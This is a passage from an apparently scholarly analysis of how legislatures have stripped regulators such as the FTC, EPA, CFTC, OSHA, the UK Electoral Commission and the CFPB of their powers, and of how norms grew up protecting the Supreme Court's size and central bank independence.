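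In 1981 the FTC dropped its plan to restrict advertising to young children. Beales, who thought such rules were no business of government, attributes this to practical problems. Staff had concluded that children of six and under cannot properly evaluate advertising, but found no workable way to keep it from them. Pertschuk, who had championed the plan, found it unsurprising that a chastened agency had discovered no remedy. He also noted that the agency had never asked for permission to resume its insurance studies. Congress's 1980 ban remains in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The *Children's Health Federal Trade Commission Authority Restoration Act*, a 2005–06 bill, would have repealed it.

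The funeral rule took effect in 1984 and still applies. Pertschuk attributed its early survival to its simplicity, the support of organised older people, and the isolation of funeral directors from the rest of business. Even the lobbyists fighting the advertising plan had worked against the amendment to kill the funeral rule, because they feared the amendment was unpopular enough to defeat the whole bill. Both rules came from the same agency and faced the same Congress, so differences in who defended and opposed them probably explain much of the difference in outcome.

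### The Environmental Protection Agency, 1995–96

When Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995, many of them wanted to relax environmental law. Buccino and Wetstone (1997), in *Environmental Policy Battles in the Congressional Budget Process*, count more than 60 proposals to do so. Both worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which fought them. In their account, bills to amend the environmental statutes directly met so much public opposition that sponsors instead attached riders to spending bills. Congress had to pass 13 spending bills a year, and the committees that wrote them held few hearings.

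The EPA's spending bill contained 17 riders, most of which would have lasted a year. The riders would have stopped the agency from spending money on protecting wetlands, controlling sewage overflows or setting limits on arsenic and radon in tap water, and exempted oil refineries and some cement kilns from standards for toxic air pollution. The bill also gave the EPA $4.89 billion, a third less than the president had requested.

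The House reversed itself twice on the riders. On 28 July 1995 it voted 212 to 206 to remove them, with 51 Republicans joining the Democrats (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Three days later Republican leaders brought in absent members and won over one Democrat, and the riders survived on a 210–210 tie. On 2 November the House voted 227 to 194 to tell its negotiators to drop them (League of Conservation Voters, *Crippling the EPA II*, 1995).

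In the November debate, opponents of the riders argued that they would pollute the country's water and air and that they did not belong in a spending bill (Congressional Record, 1995). Louis Stokes, the Democrat who led the effort, complained that there had been no hearings and no negotiation with the minority. Jim Saxton, a Republican, said that Congress had specialised committees for amending existing law. Constance Morella, another Republican, conceded that some riders dealt with important issues but wanted those committees to handle them. Tom DeLay, a Republican leader, replied that the riders only stopped "unelected, overzealous bureaucrats" from exceeding their authority, and that every bill was the right place to deal with government abuses.

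The complaint about method is evidence of a norm, especially when it came from Republicans, whose party had written the riders. But the norm governed how Congress changed the law, and would have allowed it to take away the same powers after proper hearings. Buccino and Wetstone also accept that Congress may change environmental law if it does so openly.

One of the 17 riders would have ended the Delaney clause, a strict ban on cancer-causing pesticides in certain foods. The rider failed, but in August 1996 the same Congress replaced the ban for pesticide residues with a new safety standard, in a law that also gave children more protection. Environmental groups could accept this as a trade, and Buccino and Wetstone praise the law as an example of cooperation.

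#### What made the attempt costly

The attempt drew more attention than riders usually get. In July 1995 President Bill Clinton signed a spending law containing a rider that sped up logging in national forests, and protests followed when the logging began. The comic strip *Doonesbury* took up the subject in November. Buccino and Wetstone wonder whether Congress would have backed down without that attention.

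Republicans then learned that their own voters might object. Linda DiVall, a Republican pollster, found that 79% of respondents supported at least the current level of environmental regulation. In January 1996 she warned the party that attacking environmental programmes was a "non-starter". The finding helped the moderates who had already voted against the riders.

President Clinton was also willing to use his veto. Riders work because a spending bill has to pass, but that puts pressure on Congress as well as the president. If a president would rather let the money run out than sign, and voters blame Congress for the shutdown, the rider becomes a political risk for its sponsors. Clinton had publicly opposed the riders by the end of the summer, and he vetoed the EPA's bill on 18 December. The government partly shut down twice that winter, and polls showed that more people blamed the Republicans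 than the president.

The riders account for only part of that political damage. Clinton and Congress were also fighting over Medicare, taxes and how to balance the budget, and the government might well have shut down without any dispute over the EPA. Buccino and Wetstone give the environmental provisions a larger role than these other disputes suggest. It seems safer to conclude that the riders became too politically damaging because they were tied to a confrontation the Republicans were already losing.

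By late January 1996 Republican leaders had agreed to a temporary spending bill without controversial riders. The law that settled the year's budget in April 1996 left out most of the 17 riders, but it stopped the EPA from setting a tap-water standard for radon and from adding hazardous waste sites to its clean-up list.

Buccino and Wetstone's full list, which also covers other agencies, contains some 60 provisions from the two-year Congress, about a third of which became law in some form. For example, Congress used the transport spending bill to bar new fuel-efficiency standards for cars, and renewed the ban the following year. Most of the provisions that passed had attracted less attention than the 17 EPA riders. This fits Weingast's theory that people resist an attack more easily when everyone can see it, though Congress may also have passed these provisions because fewer people disliked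 them.

The EPA lost funding even where the riders failed. During the seven months without a settled budget, its funding ran more than 20% below the previous year's level. It cancelled hundreds of inspections, and inspections in the Washington region fell by 90%. On the day of the November vote, Clinton had warned in his *Statement on Congressional Action on Proposed Environmental Legislation* (Clinton, 1995) that even without the riders, the Republican budget would halve funding for environmental enforcement.

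### The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, 2000 and 2010

Unlike the EPA, which had the support of a president and millions of voters, the CFTC had almost no support when it asked in 1998 whether it should regulate privately traded derivatives more closely. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a company will default. The CFTC regulated exchange-traded derivatives, but banks were increasingly selling others, mostly swaps, directly to their customers. The CFTC had exempted many swaps from its rules in 1993, and its legal authority over them was open to dispute.

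In May 1998 Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a paper inviting comments on possible new safeguards for swaps. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly objected the same day. They feared the paper would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. That October Congress used a spending law to bar the CFTC from making new rules on swaps for about six months. Born opposed the freeze, but she left office in 1999. Her successor joined the other three agencies in recommending that Congress exclude most swaps between large financial institutions from the CFTC's authority.

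The House passed a bill to do this by 377 votes to 4 in October 2000. In December, Congress enacted a later version, the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, as part of a large spending bill. Clinton had refused to let Congress use spending bills against the EPA, but his administration wanted this change, and he signed it. Born objected to the policy because she thought a fast-growing market needed oversight. Few people outside finance knew about the change, and there was no public campaign against taking the CFTC's authority away.

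The face value of privately traded derivatives grew roughly sevenfold between the end of 2000 and mid-2008. The insurer American International Group sold far more protection against default than it could pay for, and the government committed about $180 billion to rescuing it. Congress restored the CFTC's authority only after the financial crisis had made the harm from its absence easy to see. The Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010 put most swaps under the CFTC and the rest under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The official inquiry into the crisis called the 2000 law a key turning point, although its dissenting members disagreed, and nobody can know how the CFTC would have used the authority.

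### OSHA and the Congressional Review Act, 2001

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety standards for American workplaces. It worked for ten years on a rule about ergonomics, the design of work to avoid injuries such as strained backs and damaged wrists. Congress delayed the rule with riders in the 1990s, and OSHA issued it in November 2000, a week after the presidential election. The rule covered about 100 million workers and required employers to respond when a job caused such injuries. OSHA estimated the cost at $4.5 billion a year and the benefits at about twice that, while business groups expected far higher costs.

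Congress cancelled the rule using the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which it had never used successfully before. Under the Act, an agency must send each new rule to both chambers before it takes effect. Members who object can introduce a resolution of disapproval, which the Senate must handle under special rules for a limited period. Thirty senators can force the resolution out of committee, debate lasts at most ten hours, and nobody can amend or filibuster it. It then needs a simple majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

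The Act matters most after the presidency changes party, because a president will normally veto a resolution disapproving his own administration's rule. If an agency issues a rule too late in a session for Congress to use the full review period, the period starts again in the next session, when a new Congress and a new president may be in office. This happened to the ergonomics rule. The Senate disapproved it by 56 votes to 44 on 6 March 2001, with six Democrats joining all 50 Republicans. The House did so the next day by 223 to 206, and President George W. Bush signed the resolution on 20 March.

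After Congress disapproves a rule, the Act also bars the agency from reissuing it in "substantially the same" form, or issuing a new rule that is substantially the same, unless Congress passes another law specifically authorising it. Congress had put a similar restriction on the FTC in 1980, but the Act applies it automatically after every disapproval.

The Act does not define "substantially the same", and it limits court review of decisions made under it, so agencies have to guess which new rules it allows. They can sometimes regulate the same subject again. In 2017 Congress disapproved a rule requiring oil and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. The Securities and Exchange Commission still had a legal duty to write such a rule, and in 2020 it issued a rather different one that survived. OSHA had no such duty for ergonomics. Before the 2001 vote, Elaine Chao, the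 new labour secretary, promised to pursue a comprehensive approach that might include another rule, but in 2002 her department settled on voluntary guidelines. OSHA has never issued another general ergonomics standard, which it would have to spend years writing without knowing whether the Act allowed it.

Labour unions and most Democrats defended the rule because they thought it would prevent injuries. They also complained that Congress was discarding a decade of work after a few hours of debate, an objection to haste and procedure like the one raised over the EPA riders. The complaint had little effect, perhaps because OSHA had itself hurried to finish the rule before the new president took office, and because the Act openly authorised what Congress was doing.

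Congress did not use the Act successfully again until 2017, when Republicans already held both chambers and had just won the presidency from the Democrats. They disapproved 16 rules in two years. The long gap probably reflects how rarely the political conditions the Act needs had occurred, rather than a belief among legislators that the Act was improper. President Barack Obama was very unlikely to sign resolutions against his own agencies, and Democrats used the Act three times themselves after regaining power in 2021.

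### The UK Electoral Commission, 2022

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons needs no special procedure to change a regulator's powers. The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and enforces the rules on political finance, angered many Conservatives after the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union by fining the official Leave campaign £61,000 for breaking spending limits. In 2020 the Conservative Party's co-chair suggested abolishing the commission if it could not be reformed.

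The Elections Act 2022 let ministers, with Parliament's approval, issue a statement of the government's priorities, which the Electoral Commission must take into account. It also prevented the commission from bringing criminal prosecutions. The commission had always left those to the police and prosecutors, but it had been planning to bring some itself. The commission kept its power to impose civil fines.

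In this case the objectors came closest to defending a regulator's independence as such. All but one of the commissioners signed a public letter arguing that the statement was inconsistent with the role of an independent electoral body. A Commons committee with a Conservative chair criticised the plan, and the House of Lords voted to remove the government's power to issue statements. Their argument depended on the commission's function rather than on any particular decision it had made, because a governing party that guides the election regulator may gain an advantage over its rivals. Ministers already set priorities for a regulator of water companies, and the same people might not have objected to that.

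Ministers replied that the commission would only have to consider the statement, not obey it. The Commons restored the clause, the Lords gave way, and the first statement took effect in February 2024. Labour had opposed the change and later moved to reverse it, after winning the general election that July. The change of government gave the objectors a chance of success, since their arguments had not changed. In 2025 the new government also proposed raising the commission's maximum fine from £20,000 to £500,000.

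### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2025–26

The designers of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending, tried to keep it out of disputes over annual spending. Under the Dodd–Frank Act, the bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a ceiling that was originally 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Opponents challenged this arrangement in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 2024 by seven votes to two.

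In 2025 Senate Republicans then set out to lower the ceiling through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets some tax and spending bills pass without facing a filibuster. They first proposed zero. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that this broke a rule limiting reconciliation to budget matters, so the Republicans proposed 6.5% instead. The bill passed the Senate 51 to 50 with the vice-president's vote, and President Trump signed it on 4 July. The most the bureau could draw that year fell from about $823 million to about $446 million.

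The parliamentarian's ruling saved the bureau from losing all its regular income, but it concerned the proper use of a budget procedure and did not depend on the bureau's merits or popularity. Democrats and consumer groups defended the bureau mainly by pointing to the money it had recovered for consumers. Banks and lenders had opposed the bureau since its creation, while the people it had helped were scattered and mostly unorganised.

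The bureau kept its legal powers, but its leaders did not want to use many of them. Under Russell Vought, Trump's acting director, the bureau stopped much of its work in 2025 and tried to dismiss most of its staff, which led to a long court fight. In November 2025 the administration argued that the bureau could not draw any money because the Federal Reserve was running at a loss and so had no earnings to share. A federal judge rejected that argument in December, and the bureau asked for more money in January 2026.

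The lower ceiling does not expire, so only a new law can raise it. Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2026 and had no reason to raise it. The Democrats who won Congress in November 2026 could pass a higher ceiling through reconciliation, but Trump could veto it. So at the end of 2026 the bureau had little chance of regaining its old ceiling before the next presidential election.

### The pattern across the cases

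| Regulator | Power at stake | Instrument | Main objections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 1980 | Rules against unfair advertising to children; other pending proceedings | Limits attached to its authorisation | Policy; interference in pending cases | Ban on the advertising rule remains; funeral rule survived |
| EPA, 1995–96 | Enforcement of water, air and wetlands law | Riders and budget cuts | Policy; use of spending bills without hearings | Most of the 17 riders failed; some others passed |
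| CFTC, 2000 | Authority over privately traded derivatives | Exemption, after a temporary freeze | Policy, from a few people | Lost in 2000; largely granted in 2010 |
| OSHA, 2001 | Ergonomics rule | Disapproval under the Congressional Review Act | Policy; haste | Rule lost; no replacement |
| UK Electoral Commission, 2022 | Freedom from government guidance; ability to prosecute | Ordinary Act of Parliament | Independence of an election regulator | Lost; a later government moved to reverse it |
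| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2025 | Income to use its powers | Lower funding ceiling through reconciliation | Policy; budget procedure | Powers remain, with about half the maximum income |

Across the six cases, opponents appealed to narrow principles: that legislators should leave pending cases alone, that they should not rewrite laws through spending bills, or that a government should not direct the body that oversees elections. A general norm against stripping regulators of their powers was not prominent in the defence in any of the cases. A legislature can satisfy the first two principles and still remove any power it likes, provided it waits for the proceedings to end and holds hearings, and the third protects very few regulators.

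The cases differ most clearly in whether the chief executive defended the regulator. Carter and Clinton both threatened vetoes, and the FTC and EPA kept most of what Congress had tried to take. In the other four cases, the president or prime minister supported the change, and it went through. Public anger may have mattered mainly because it made a veto more attractive. Carter's staff became firmer after millions of viewers saw a *60 Minutes* report on the FTC, and Clinton opposed the riders more firmly after the protests over logging.

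Veto points also make lost powers hard to recover. To restore a power that Congress has removed, the regulator's supporters must pass a new law, which opponents can block at the same veto points. The FTC has lacked its power over children's advertising for 46 years, though nothing suggests that a majority in Congress has wanted the ban throughout that time. The CFTC needed a financial crisis to gain the authority that Congress had denied it. In Britain, where a government with a majority faces fewer obstacles, the Electoral Commission's supporters needed only to win an election.

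Six cases are too few to establish how often legislatures try to cut regulators' powers, or how often they succeed. These cases are famous partly because the fights were fierce, and quieter losses, like the car fuel-efficiency rider, may be more typical. Some of the fullest accounts come from people who took part. In 1980 and 1995, the vetoes and the public anger occurred together, so the cases cannot show whether either would have been enough alone.

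The choice of cases is also biased against finding a norm, because in every case legislators had already decided to attack the regulator. If a norm were strong enough to stop them from trying, there would be no bill, debate or vote to study, and the regulator would not appear in the table.

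## How two protections became norms: the size of the Supreme Court and central bank independence

How a norm formed is easier to see when politicians once did freely what they now avoid. Congress used to change the size of the Supreme Court every few decades, and presidents used to press the Federal Reserve openly over interest rates. Both later became widely condemned, although Congress could still enlarge the Court or set interest rates itself by passing an ordinary law.

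### From six justices to nine

The Constitution does not fix the number of justices. Congress started with six in 1789 and changed the number seven times by 1869. It made many of these changes because justices also travelled the country to hear cases in regional circuits, and new circuits needed new justices.

Party advantage also influenced the Court's size. In 1801 the outgoing Federalists provided that the Court would shrink to five at the next vacancy, which would have denied the incoming president, Thomas Jefferson, an appointment. His allies restored the sixth seat before a vacancy arose. In 1837 Democrats enlarged the Court to nine and drew nine circuits, most of which contained only slave states. By custom one justice lived in each circuit, so slave states supplied a majority of the Court until the Civil War. Republicans added a tenth seat in 1863, which Abraham Lincoln filled. They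 cut the number to seven in 1866 under Andrew Johnson, whom they distrusted, and raised it to nine in 1869 for Ulysses Grant.

Grove concludes that the nineteenth century had no convention against changing the Court's size for ideological reasons. Bradley and Siegel read the same history more cautiously. Historians dispute why Congress shrank the Court in 1866, because the Chief Justice had suggested a smaller Court in the hope of higher salaries. Grant's appointees helped reverse a ruling against paper money, but Congress had passed the 1869 Act enlarging the Court before that ruling. Bradley and Siegel find no case in which Congress changed the Court's size because it disliked particular decisions, which is what Roosevelt asked it to do.

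### The 1937 plan

Roosevelt wanted to appoint an extra justice for each member of the Court who was over 70, had served ten years and did not retire within six months. The Court could have grown to fifteen justices. He first claimed that elderly judges had fallen behind with their work. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes refuted this in a letter to the Senate. In March 1937 Roosevelt admitted on the radio that he wanted "new blood" because the justices were making policy.

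Roosevelt's administration thought adding justices was legally safer than taking cases away from the Court. An internal memorandum of December 1936 called it the only option that was "certainly constitutional". Yet Bradley and Siegel also cite a 1938 account in which Roosevelt and his attorney general privately called the idea a "taboo". Raymond Moley, a Columbia law professor, told senators that a "custom of the Constitution" forbade it and bound officials as firmly as the written text. One elderly woman objected that nine judges had been enough for George Washington, although the Court had only six in his time.

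The plan came close to passing. The historian William Leuchtenburg thinks it was still likely to pass in late March, though the legal historian Barry Cushman doubts that it could have survived a filibuster. Support then fell as the justices began to uphold economic laws. In June the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 10 to 8 against the bill and urged a rejection so emphatic that "its parallel will never again be presented". A milder version, with one new justice for each sitting justice over 75, still had considerable support until Joseph Robinson, the Senate leader who was leading the effort to pass it, died in July.

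Grove argues that a proposal that came this close to succeeding cannot have been out of bounds. She seems to overstate this slightly, since the private talk of a taboo shows Roosevelt knew that many people would find the method improper. But a large part of Congress was willing to ignore the taboo, so it was at most a weak norm.

### How the norm hardened

In 1954 the Senate voted 58 to 19 for a constitutional amendment that would have fixed the Court at nine justices. Its sponsor, the Maryland Republican John Butler, stressed how narrowly Roosevelt had failed to enlarge the Court and called the lack of a fixed number a loophole. Butler's supporters cited the changes to the Court's size in the 1860s as precedents that a future president might follow. They did not claim that the amendment would restore a convention Roosevelt had broken, as the amendment on presidential terms arguably had.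 A House committee shelved Butler's amendment, partly because some members wanted to remain free to adjust the Court's size to its workload.

Grove dates the convention from the late 1950s, when politicians began to use "court packing" as an accusation. Politicians on both sides plainly expected it to damage their opponents. In 1958 opponents of a bill to take cases from the Supreme Court compared it to Roosevelt's 1937 plan, although the bill would not have changed the number of justices. Its sponsor called the comparison "specious". In 1987 Joseph Biden, then a senator, likened Ronald Reagan's nomination of Robert Bork to the same plan. In 2013 Republicans accused Barack Obama of packing an appeals court by filling three vacant seats, and proposed a "Stop Court-Packing Act" that would have reduced that court to eight judges.

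Accusations like these are easy to make, so they are weaker evidence of a norm than what the Court's opponents chose not to do. Conservatives spent decades attacking its rulings on abortion, school prayer and criminal procedure, and proposed many laws to limit its jurisdiction. Yet Grove found only one law professor, and no politician, who called for extra justices after the 1973 abortion ruling. But conservatives could change the Court more easily through appointments. Republican presidents made all ten appointments between 1969 and 1991, so following the norm took little restraint.

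### Custom as law and custom as convention

Lawyers can use a long practice as what Bradley and Siegel call "historical gloss", which helps to settle what the Constitution means, or as evidence of a convention. In 2014, for example, the Supreme Court used past practice as gloss to decide when presidents may make appointments without the Senate. Bradley and Siegel distinguish the two uses mainly by how people object to a proposal. Critics who say that it would be illegal are treating the practice as gloss, while those who concede that it would be legal but still call it a breach of duty are treating the practice as a convention.

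Critics of the 1937 plan to enlarge the Supreme Court argued both that it was unconstitutional and that Congress should reject it even if it was legal. The Senate committee wrote that "constitutionally, the bill can have no sanction". Erwin Griswold, a Harvard law professor, mentioned possible legal arguments but told senators that constitutionality was "not the real issue". He compared the plan to impeaching a president for purely political reasons, which he thought Congress had the power to do but should not. Others said the plan violated the "spirit" of the Constitution, which could be either kind of objection.

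Politicians can often leave unclear whether the Court's size is protected by law or only by convention. This may help them, because they can condemn a proposal to change it without giving up the power to do so in an emergency. Judges and government lawyers have to decide which it is. A court could strike down a law adding justices if 150 years without a change in size have become a gloss on the Constitution, perhaps on the word "proper" in Congress's power to pass "necessary and proper" laws, but not if they have only produced a convention. Bradley and Siegel do not say which view is right, and most scholars think Congress may lawfully add justices.

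A regulator created by statute could hope only for a convention, because gloss needs a constitutional text or structure to interpret.

### Why the courts' jurisdiction went unprotected

Butler's 1954 amendment would also have guaranteed the Supreme Court's power to hear constitutional cases. He called it "abhorrent" that Congress had taken away a pending appeal in the *McCardle* affair. Six days after the Senate voted on the amendment, the Court ruled against segregated schools, and over the next three years it protected suspected communists in a series of cases. By 1958 Butler was co-sponsoring a bill to remove part of the jurisdiction he had wanted to guarantee, and citing *McCardle* to support it. He said he had "learned from experience". The Senate defeated the bill by only 49 votes to 41, and 27 of the senators who had backed the amendment also backed the bill.

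Since then members of Congress have condemned court packing and voted openly for jurisdiction stripping, although Roosevelt's lawyers had thought stripping was legally more doubtful. The legal merits therefore do not explain the difference. Grove attributes it partly to what lawyers were taught. She examined 39 law school casebooks published between 1895 and 1980. Most early ones ignored *McCardle*. An influential 1953 casebook featured it prominently but included doubts about its reach. From the 1970s, casebooks defended Congress's power on the grounds that proposals to limit jurisdiction let elected politicians register disagreement with judges, and that judicial review is easier to accept in a democracy if Congress could curtail it.

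Grove points out that both arguments would equally support adding justices, and that Jackson made the first in 1937. The casebooks never applied them to court-packing. Instead, the casebooks presented Roosevelt's plan as a historical crisis and did not mention that most academics thought it lawful.

Double Aspect's *Judicial Independence in America*, a commentary on a draft of her article, objects that this does not explain why one story caught on and another did not. Senators were also treating the two methods differently by 1958, well before the casebooks argued for Congress's power, so the books probably reinforced the difference more than they caused it.

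A simpler explanation is that Congress cannot avoid changing jurisdiction. It has to decide which court hears tax disputes or patent appeals, and Double Aspect argues that some such control is necessary for justice to work well. A norm would therefore have to distinguish improper limits from routine ones, and it is difficult to draw that line where both parties will accept it. Keeping the Court at nine justices requires no such judgment, and Congress can go for generations without changing that number.

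Congress also used to dismiss judges by abolishing their courts, which is the closest parallel to closing a regulator. It abolished sixteen judgeships in 1802, closed a court in the District of Columbia in 1863 to remove suspected Confederate sympathisers, and nearly dismissed more judges in 1913. Grove finds that politicians gradually forgot they had this option. When Newt Gingrich, a Republican presidential candidate, suggested abolishing a liberal-leaning appeals court in 2011, fellow conservatives also rejected the idea. Legislators still abolish agencies, so they are unlikely to forget that they can.

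### How far recent proposals have weakened the norm

In her early 2018 article, Grove warned that such norms could weaken as the parties grew further apart. Within about a year, several Democratic presidential candidates had said they were open to a larger Court. They argued that Republicans had broken faith first, by refusing to consider Obama's nominee in 2016. Support for expansion grew in October 2020, when Republicans confirmed Amy Coney Barrett eight days before a presidential election. In April 2021 four congressional Democrats, including the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, introduced a bill to add four justices.

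Democratic leaders did not take up the bill. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi said she had no plans to bring it to a vote. President Biden had said he was "not a fan" of enlarging the Court, and a commission he appointed took no position on it. In 2024 he proposed 18-year terms for justices instead. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who might have been in the majority more often on a larger Court, had said in 2019 that nine seemed "a good number". Republicans proposed amendments to fix the number at nine, as Butler had.

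By Grove's definition the convention has weakened badly. She requires that a politician who proposes the measure faces condemnation from supporters as well as opponents, yet dozens of House Democrats put their names to the bill. The fact that nobody enacted it proves little. Democrats held exactly half the Senate in 2021 and could not have passed it without ending the filibuster, which at least two of their own senators refused to do. (Surveys of what voters think of a larger Court are a separate kind of evidence.)

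The norm has also never extended far beyond the federal Supreme Court. In 2016 Republican legislatures in Arizona and Georgia each added two seats to their state's highest court, giving the state's Republican governor two justices to appoint.

### Central banks, from the 1951 Accord to the 1990s

The Federal Reserve was not independent in the 1940s. From 1942 it bought as many government bonds as necessary to hold the long-term interest rate at 2.5%, so that the Treasury could borrow cheaply for the war. It was still doing so in 1950, when the Korean War set off a burst of inflation. Its officials wanted to stop, but President Harry Truman wanted them to continue.

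In January 1951 Truman summoned the Fed's whole policy committee to the White House, and his staff then announced that it had agreed to support the bond market. Marriner Eccles, a former chairman who was still on the board, gave reporters the committee's own record of the meeting, which contained no such promise. On 4 March, although Congress had passed no new law, the Treasury and the Fed announced an "accord" that let the Fed stop fixing the rate on government bonds.

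The accord did not end presidential pressure. White House tapes later showed that Richard Nixon pushed Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman, for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. Inflation averaged 13.5% in 1980. Economists disagree about how much of that inflation to blame on Nixon, since oil prices had soared and many officials misjudged how low unemployment could go without raising inflation. But the episode became the standard warning against political control of interest rates.

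Paul Volcker, who became Fed chairman in 1979, brought inflation down to 3.2% by 1983. Doing so took interest rates near 20% and raised unemployment, which reached 10.8% in late 1982. Some members of Congress wanted to impeach him. Robert Byrd, the Senate Democratic leader, introduced a bill to force rates down, but it did not pass. A decade later, Bill Clinton's administration adopted a rule of not commenting publicly on the Fed's decisions. The previous administration had openly called for lower rates, so this part of the American norm dates only from the 1990s.

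Other countries changed their laws to make central banks more independent. New Zealand gave its central bank independence to pursue an inflation target in 1989, the European Union wrote central bank independence into the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, and Japan revised its law in 1997. In May 1997, Britain's new Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. The Conservatives opposed the change at first but accepted it in 2000, and after that neither main party proposed to reverse it.

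### The time-inconsistency argument

Economists had already given a reason for these reforms. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government may make a sincere promise and later do better by breaking it, even though nothing has changed. Robert Barro and David Gordon developed this argument for inflation in 1983. When prices rise faster than people expected, employment can briefly rise too, because wages have already been agreed and labour becomes cheaper for firms.

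A version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *p* be inflation and *e* the inflation people expected, both in percent. Suppose each point of surprise is worth 4 to the government, and that inflation does more harm the higher it goes:

Government's payoff = 4(*p* − *e*) − *p*²/2

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government's payoff is 0 if it keeps the promise and 16 − 8 = 8 if it breaks it with 4% inflation, so it breaks it. People who understand this expect 4% from the start, so the inflation doesn't surprise them and the government's payoff is −8. Returning to zero would lower the payoff to −16, because inflation below what people expected would reduce employment. Everyone would be better off if the government could not break its promise.

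In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If the banker weighs the harm from inflation four times as heavily, the banker's best choice is 1% inflation. People expect 1%, and the loss by the government's own measure falls from 8 to 0.5. The drawback is that this banker does less to protect jobs when a sudden shock hits the economy.

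Like any delegation, central bank independence protects monetary policy only if that independence is hard to reverse. Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that a government tempted to break its promise about inflation will also be tempted to break its promise about independence.

The statistics are consistent with the view that central bank independence lowers inflation, but they do not prove it. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Adam Posen replied that independence and low inflation might both result from a powerful financial industry that disliked inflation and defended the bank. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence was not associated with low inflation in developing countries. How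 often governments replaced the bank's governor predicted inflation better. In those countries, at least, the written law mattered less than whether governments respected it.

### Binder and Spindel's contrary account

In *The Myth of Independence* (2017), the political scientist Sarah Binder and the investment manager Mark Spindel argue that the idea of an independent Fed is misleading because the Fed and Congress depend on each other. Congress needs an institution to manage the economy and to blame when things go wrong, and the Fed needs political support to make unpopular decisions. After a crisis, Congress blames the Fed and rewrites its powers, often giving it more authority and requiring it to explain itself more.

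Binder and Spindel's main evidence is the sequence of laws. Congress created the Fed in 1913 after a banking panic. During the Depression it gave the Fed emergency lending powers, moved authority from the regional banks to the board in Washington, and removed the Treasury secretary from that board. After the inflation and unemployment of the mid-1970s, it set the Fed's goals in law and required regular reports to Congress. Binder and Spindel also collected hundreds of bills about the Fed from 1947 to 2014 and found that legislators introduced more of them when the economy was weak. They also reinterpret the 1951 accord, arguing that the Fed escaped Treasury control partly by relying more on Congress, where Senator Paul Douglas and others had backed it against Truman.

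The financial crisis of 2008 fits their account closely. Under its Depression-era powers the Fed had rescued individual firms, including American International Group. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 ended such rescues by requiring emergency loans to go through a programme that is open to a broad group of borrowers, approved in advance by the Treasury secretary, and closed to insolvent firms. The Act also gave the Fed more power to supervise large financial companies. In December 2020 Congress narrowed the Fed's options again, closing several pandemic lending programmes and barring the Treasury from funding copies of them without new legislation.

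"Audit the Fed" bills would have gone further, by removing a 1978 exemption that keeps Congress's auditors out of the Fed's interest-rate decisions. The auditors may already examine much of what the Fed does. The House passed one bill by 327 votes to 98 in 2012 and another by 333 to 92 in 2014, with many Democrats in favour. In January 2016 a similar bill won a Senate vote by 53 to 44, short of the 60 it needed to proceed. The Fed's leaders warned that such audits would let politicians second-guess each decision. House members may have relied on the Senate to stop these bills, as with the Pledge of Allegiance bill, but either way hundreds of legislators saw no risk in voting against the Fed's wishes.

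Binder and Spindel's pattern does not always hold. Inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, its highest in four decades, but Congress passed no comparable law in the next two years. Congress has rewritten the Fed's goals, structure and lending powers, but it has not taken over setting interest rates. A norm may protect that one function, or legislators may prefer to let someone else take the blame for high rates, as Binder and Spindel would expect.

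### Whether conventions of independence bind Congress

Vermeule argues that conventions, rather than rules about dismissal, explain which agencies are independent in practice. An agency can be independent without for-cause protection in its statute. The statute governing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) contains none, yet courts have assumed that its members have it. The Fed's governors have for-cause protection by law, but no equivalent rule covers the post of chair, and still no modern president has dismissed a chair. Nor does for-cause protection guarantee independence, because officials who have it may depend heavily on interest groups, the White House or congressional committees.

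Vermeule gives the example of federal prosecutors, whom presidents have been free to dismiss since a Supreme Court ruling in 1897. George W. Bush was heavily criticized when he dismissed several of them, and Vermeule interprets that criticism as the penalty for breaking a convention. He wants judges to consider such conventions when they interpret statutes, but not to enforce them directly.

Events since he wrote suggest that the protection varies widely. President Trump dismissed members of several commissions in 2025 with little political backlash. Pressure on the Fed met more resistance. In January 2026 its chairman, Jerome Powell, disclosed that the Justice Department was threatening him with criminal charges over his testimony about building repairs. He called this a pretext for pressure on interest rates. Former Fed chairs of both parties protested, and the Republican senator Thom Tillis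 said he would oppose any nominee to the Fed until the matter was resolved. The Fed also had legal protection, as *Trump v. Cook* later confirmed that its governors have for-cause protection.

Vermeule's conventions, however, restrain attempts to remove an agency's members or direct their decisions. A legislature that takes away a power does neither. The SEC is one of his main examples. Since December 2015 Congress has used a rider to stop it from requiring companies to disclose their political spending, though nobody dismissed a commissioner or told one how to vote.

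Britain is an even clearer case. When the Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, it also moved the supervision of commercial banks, one of the Bank's oldest functions, to a new regulator. The government did not regard the two decisions as inconsistent. Parliament gave supervision back to the Bank after the financial crisis.

His theory could also apply to legislatures, since the norm about the Court's size restrained Congress. But his evidence does not show that a convention against interfering with an agency's decisions also protects the agency's powers, and the histories of the Fed, the SEC and the Bank of England suggest that it usually does not.

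### What the two histories share and where they differ

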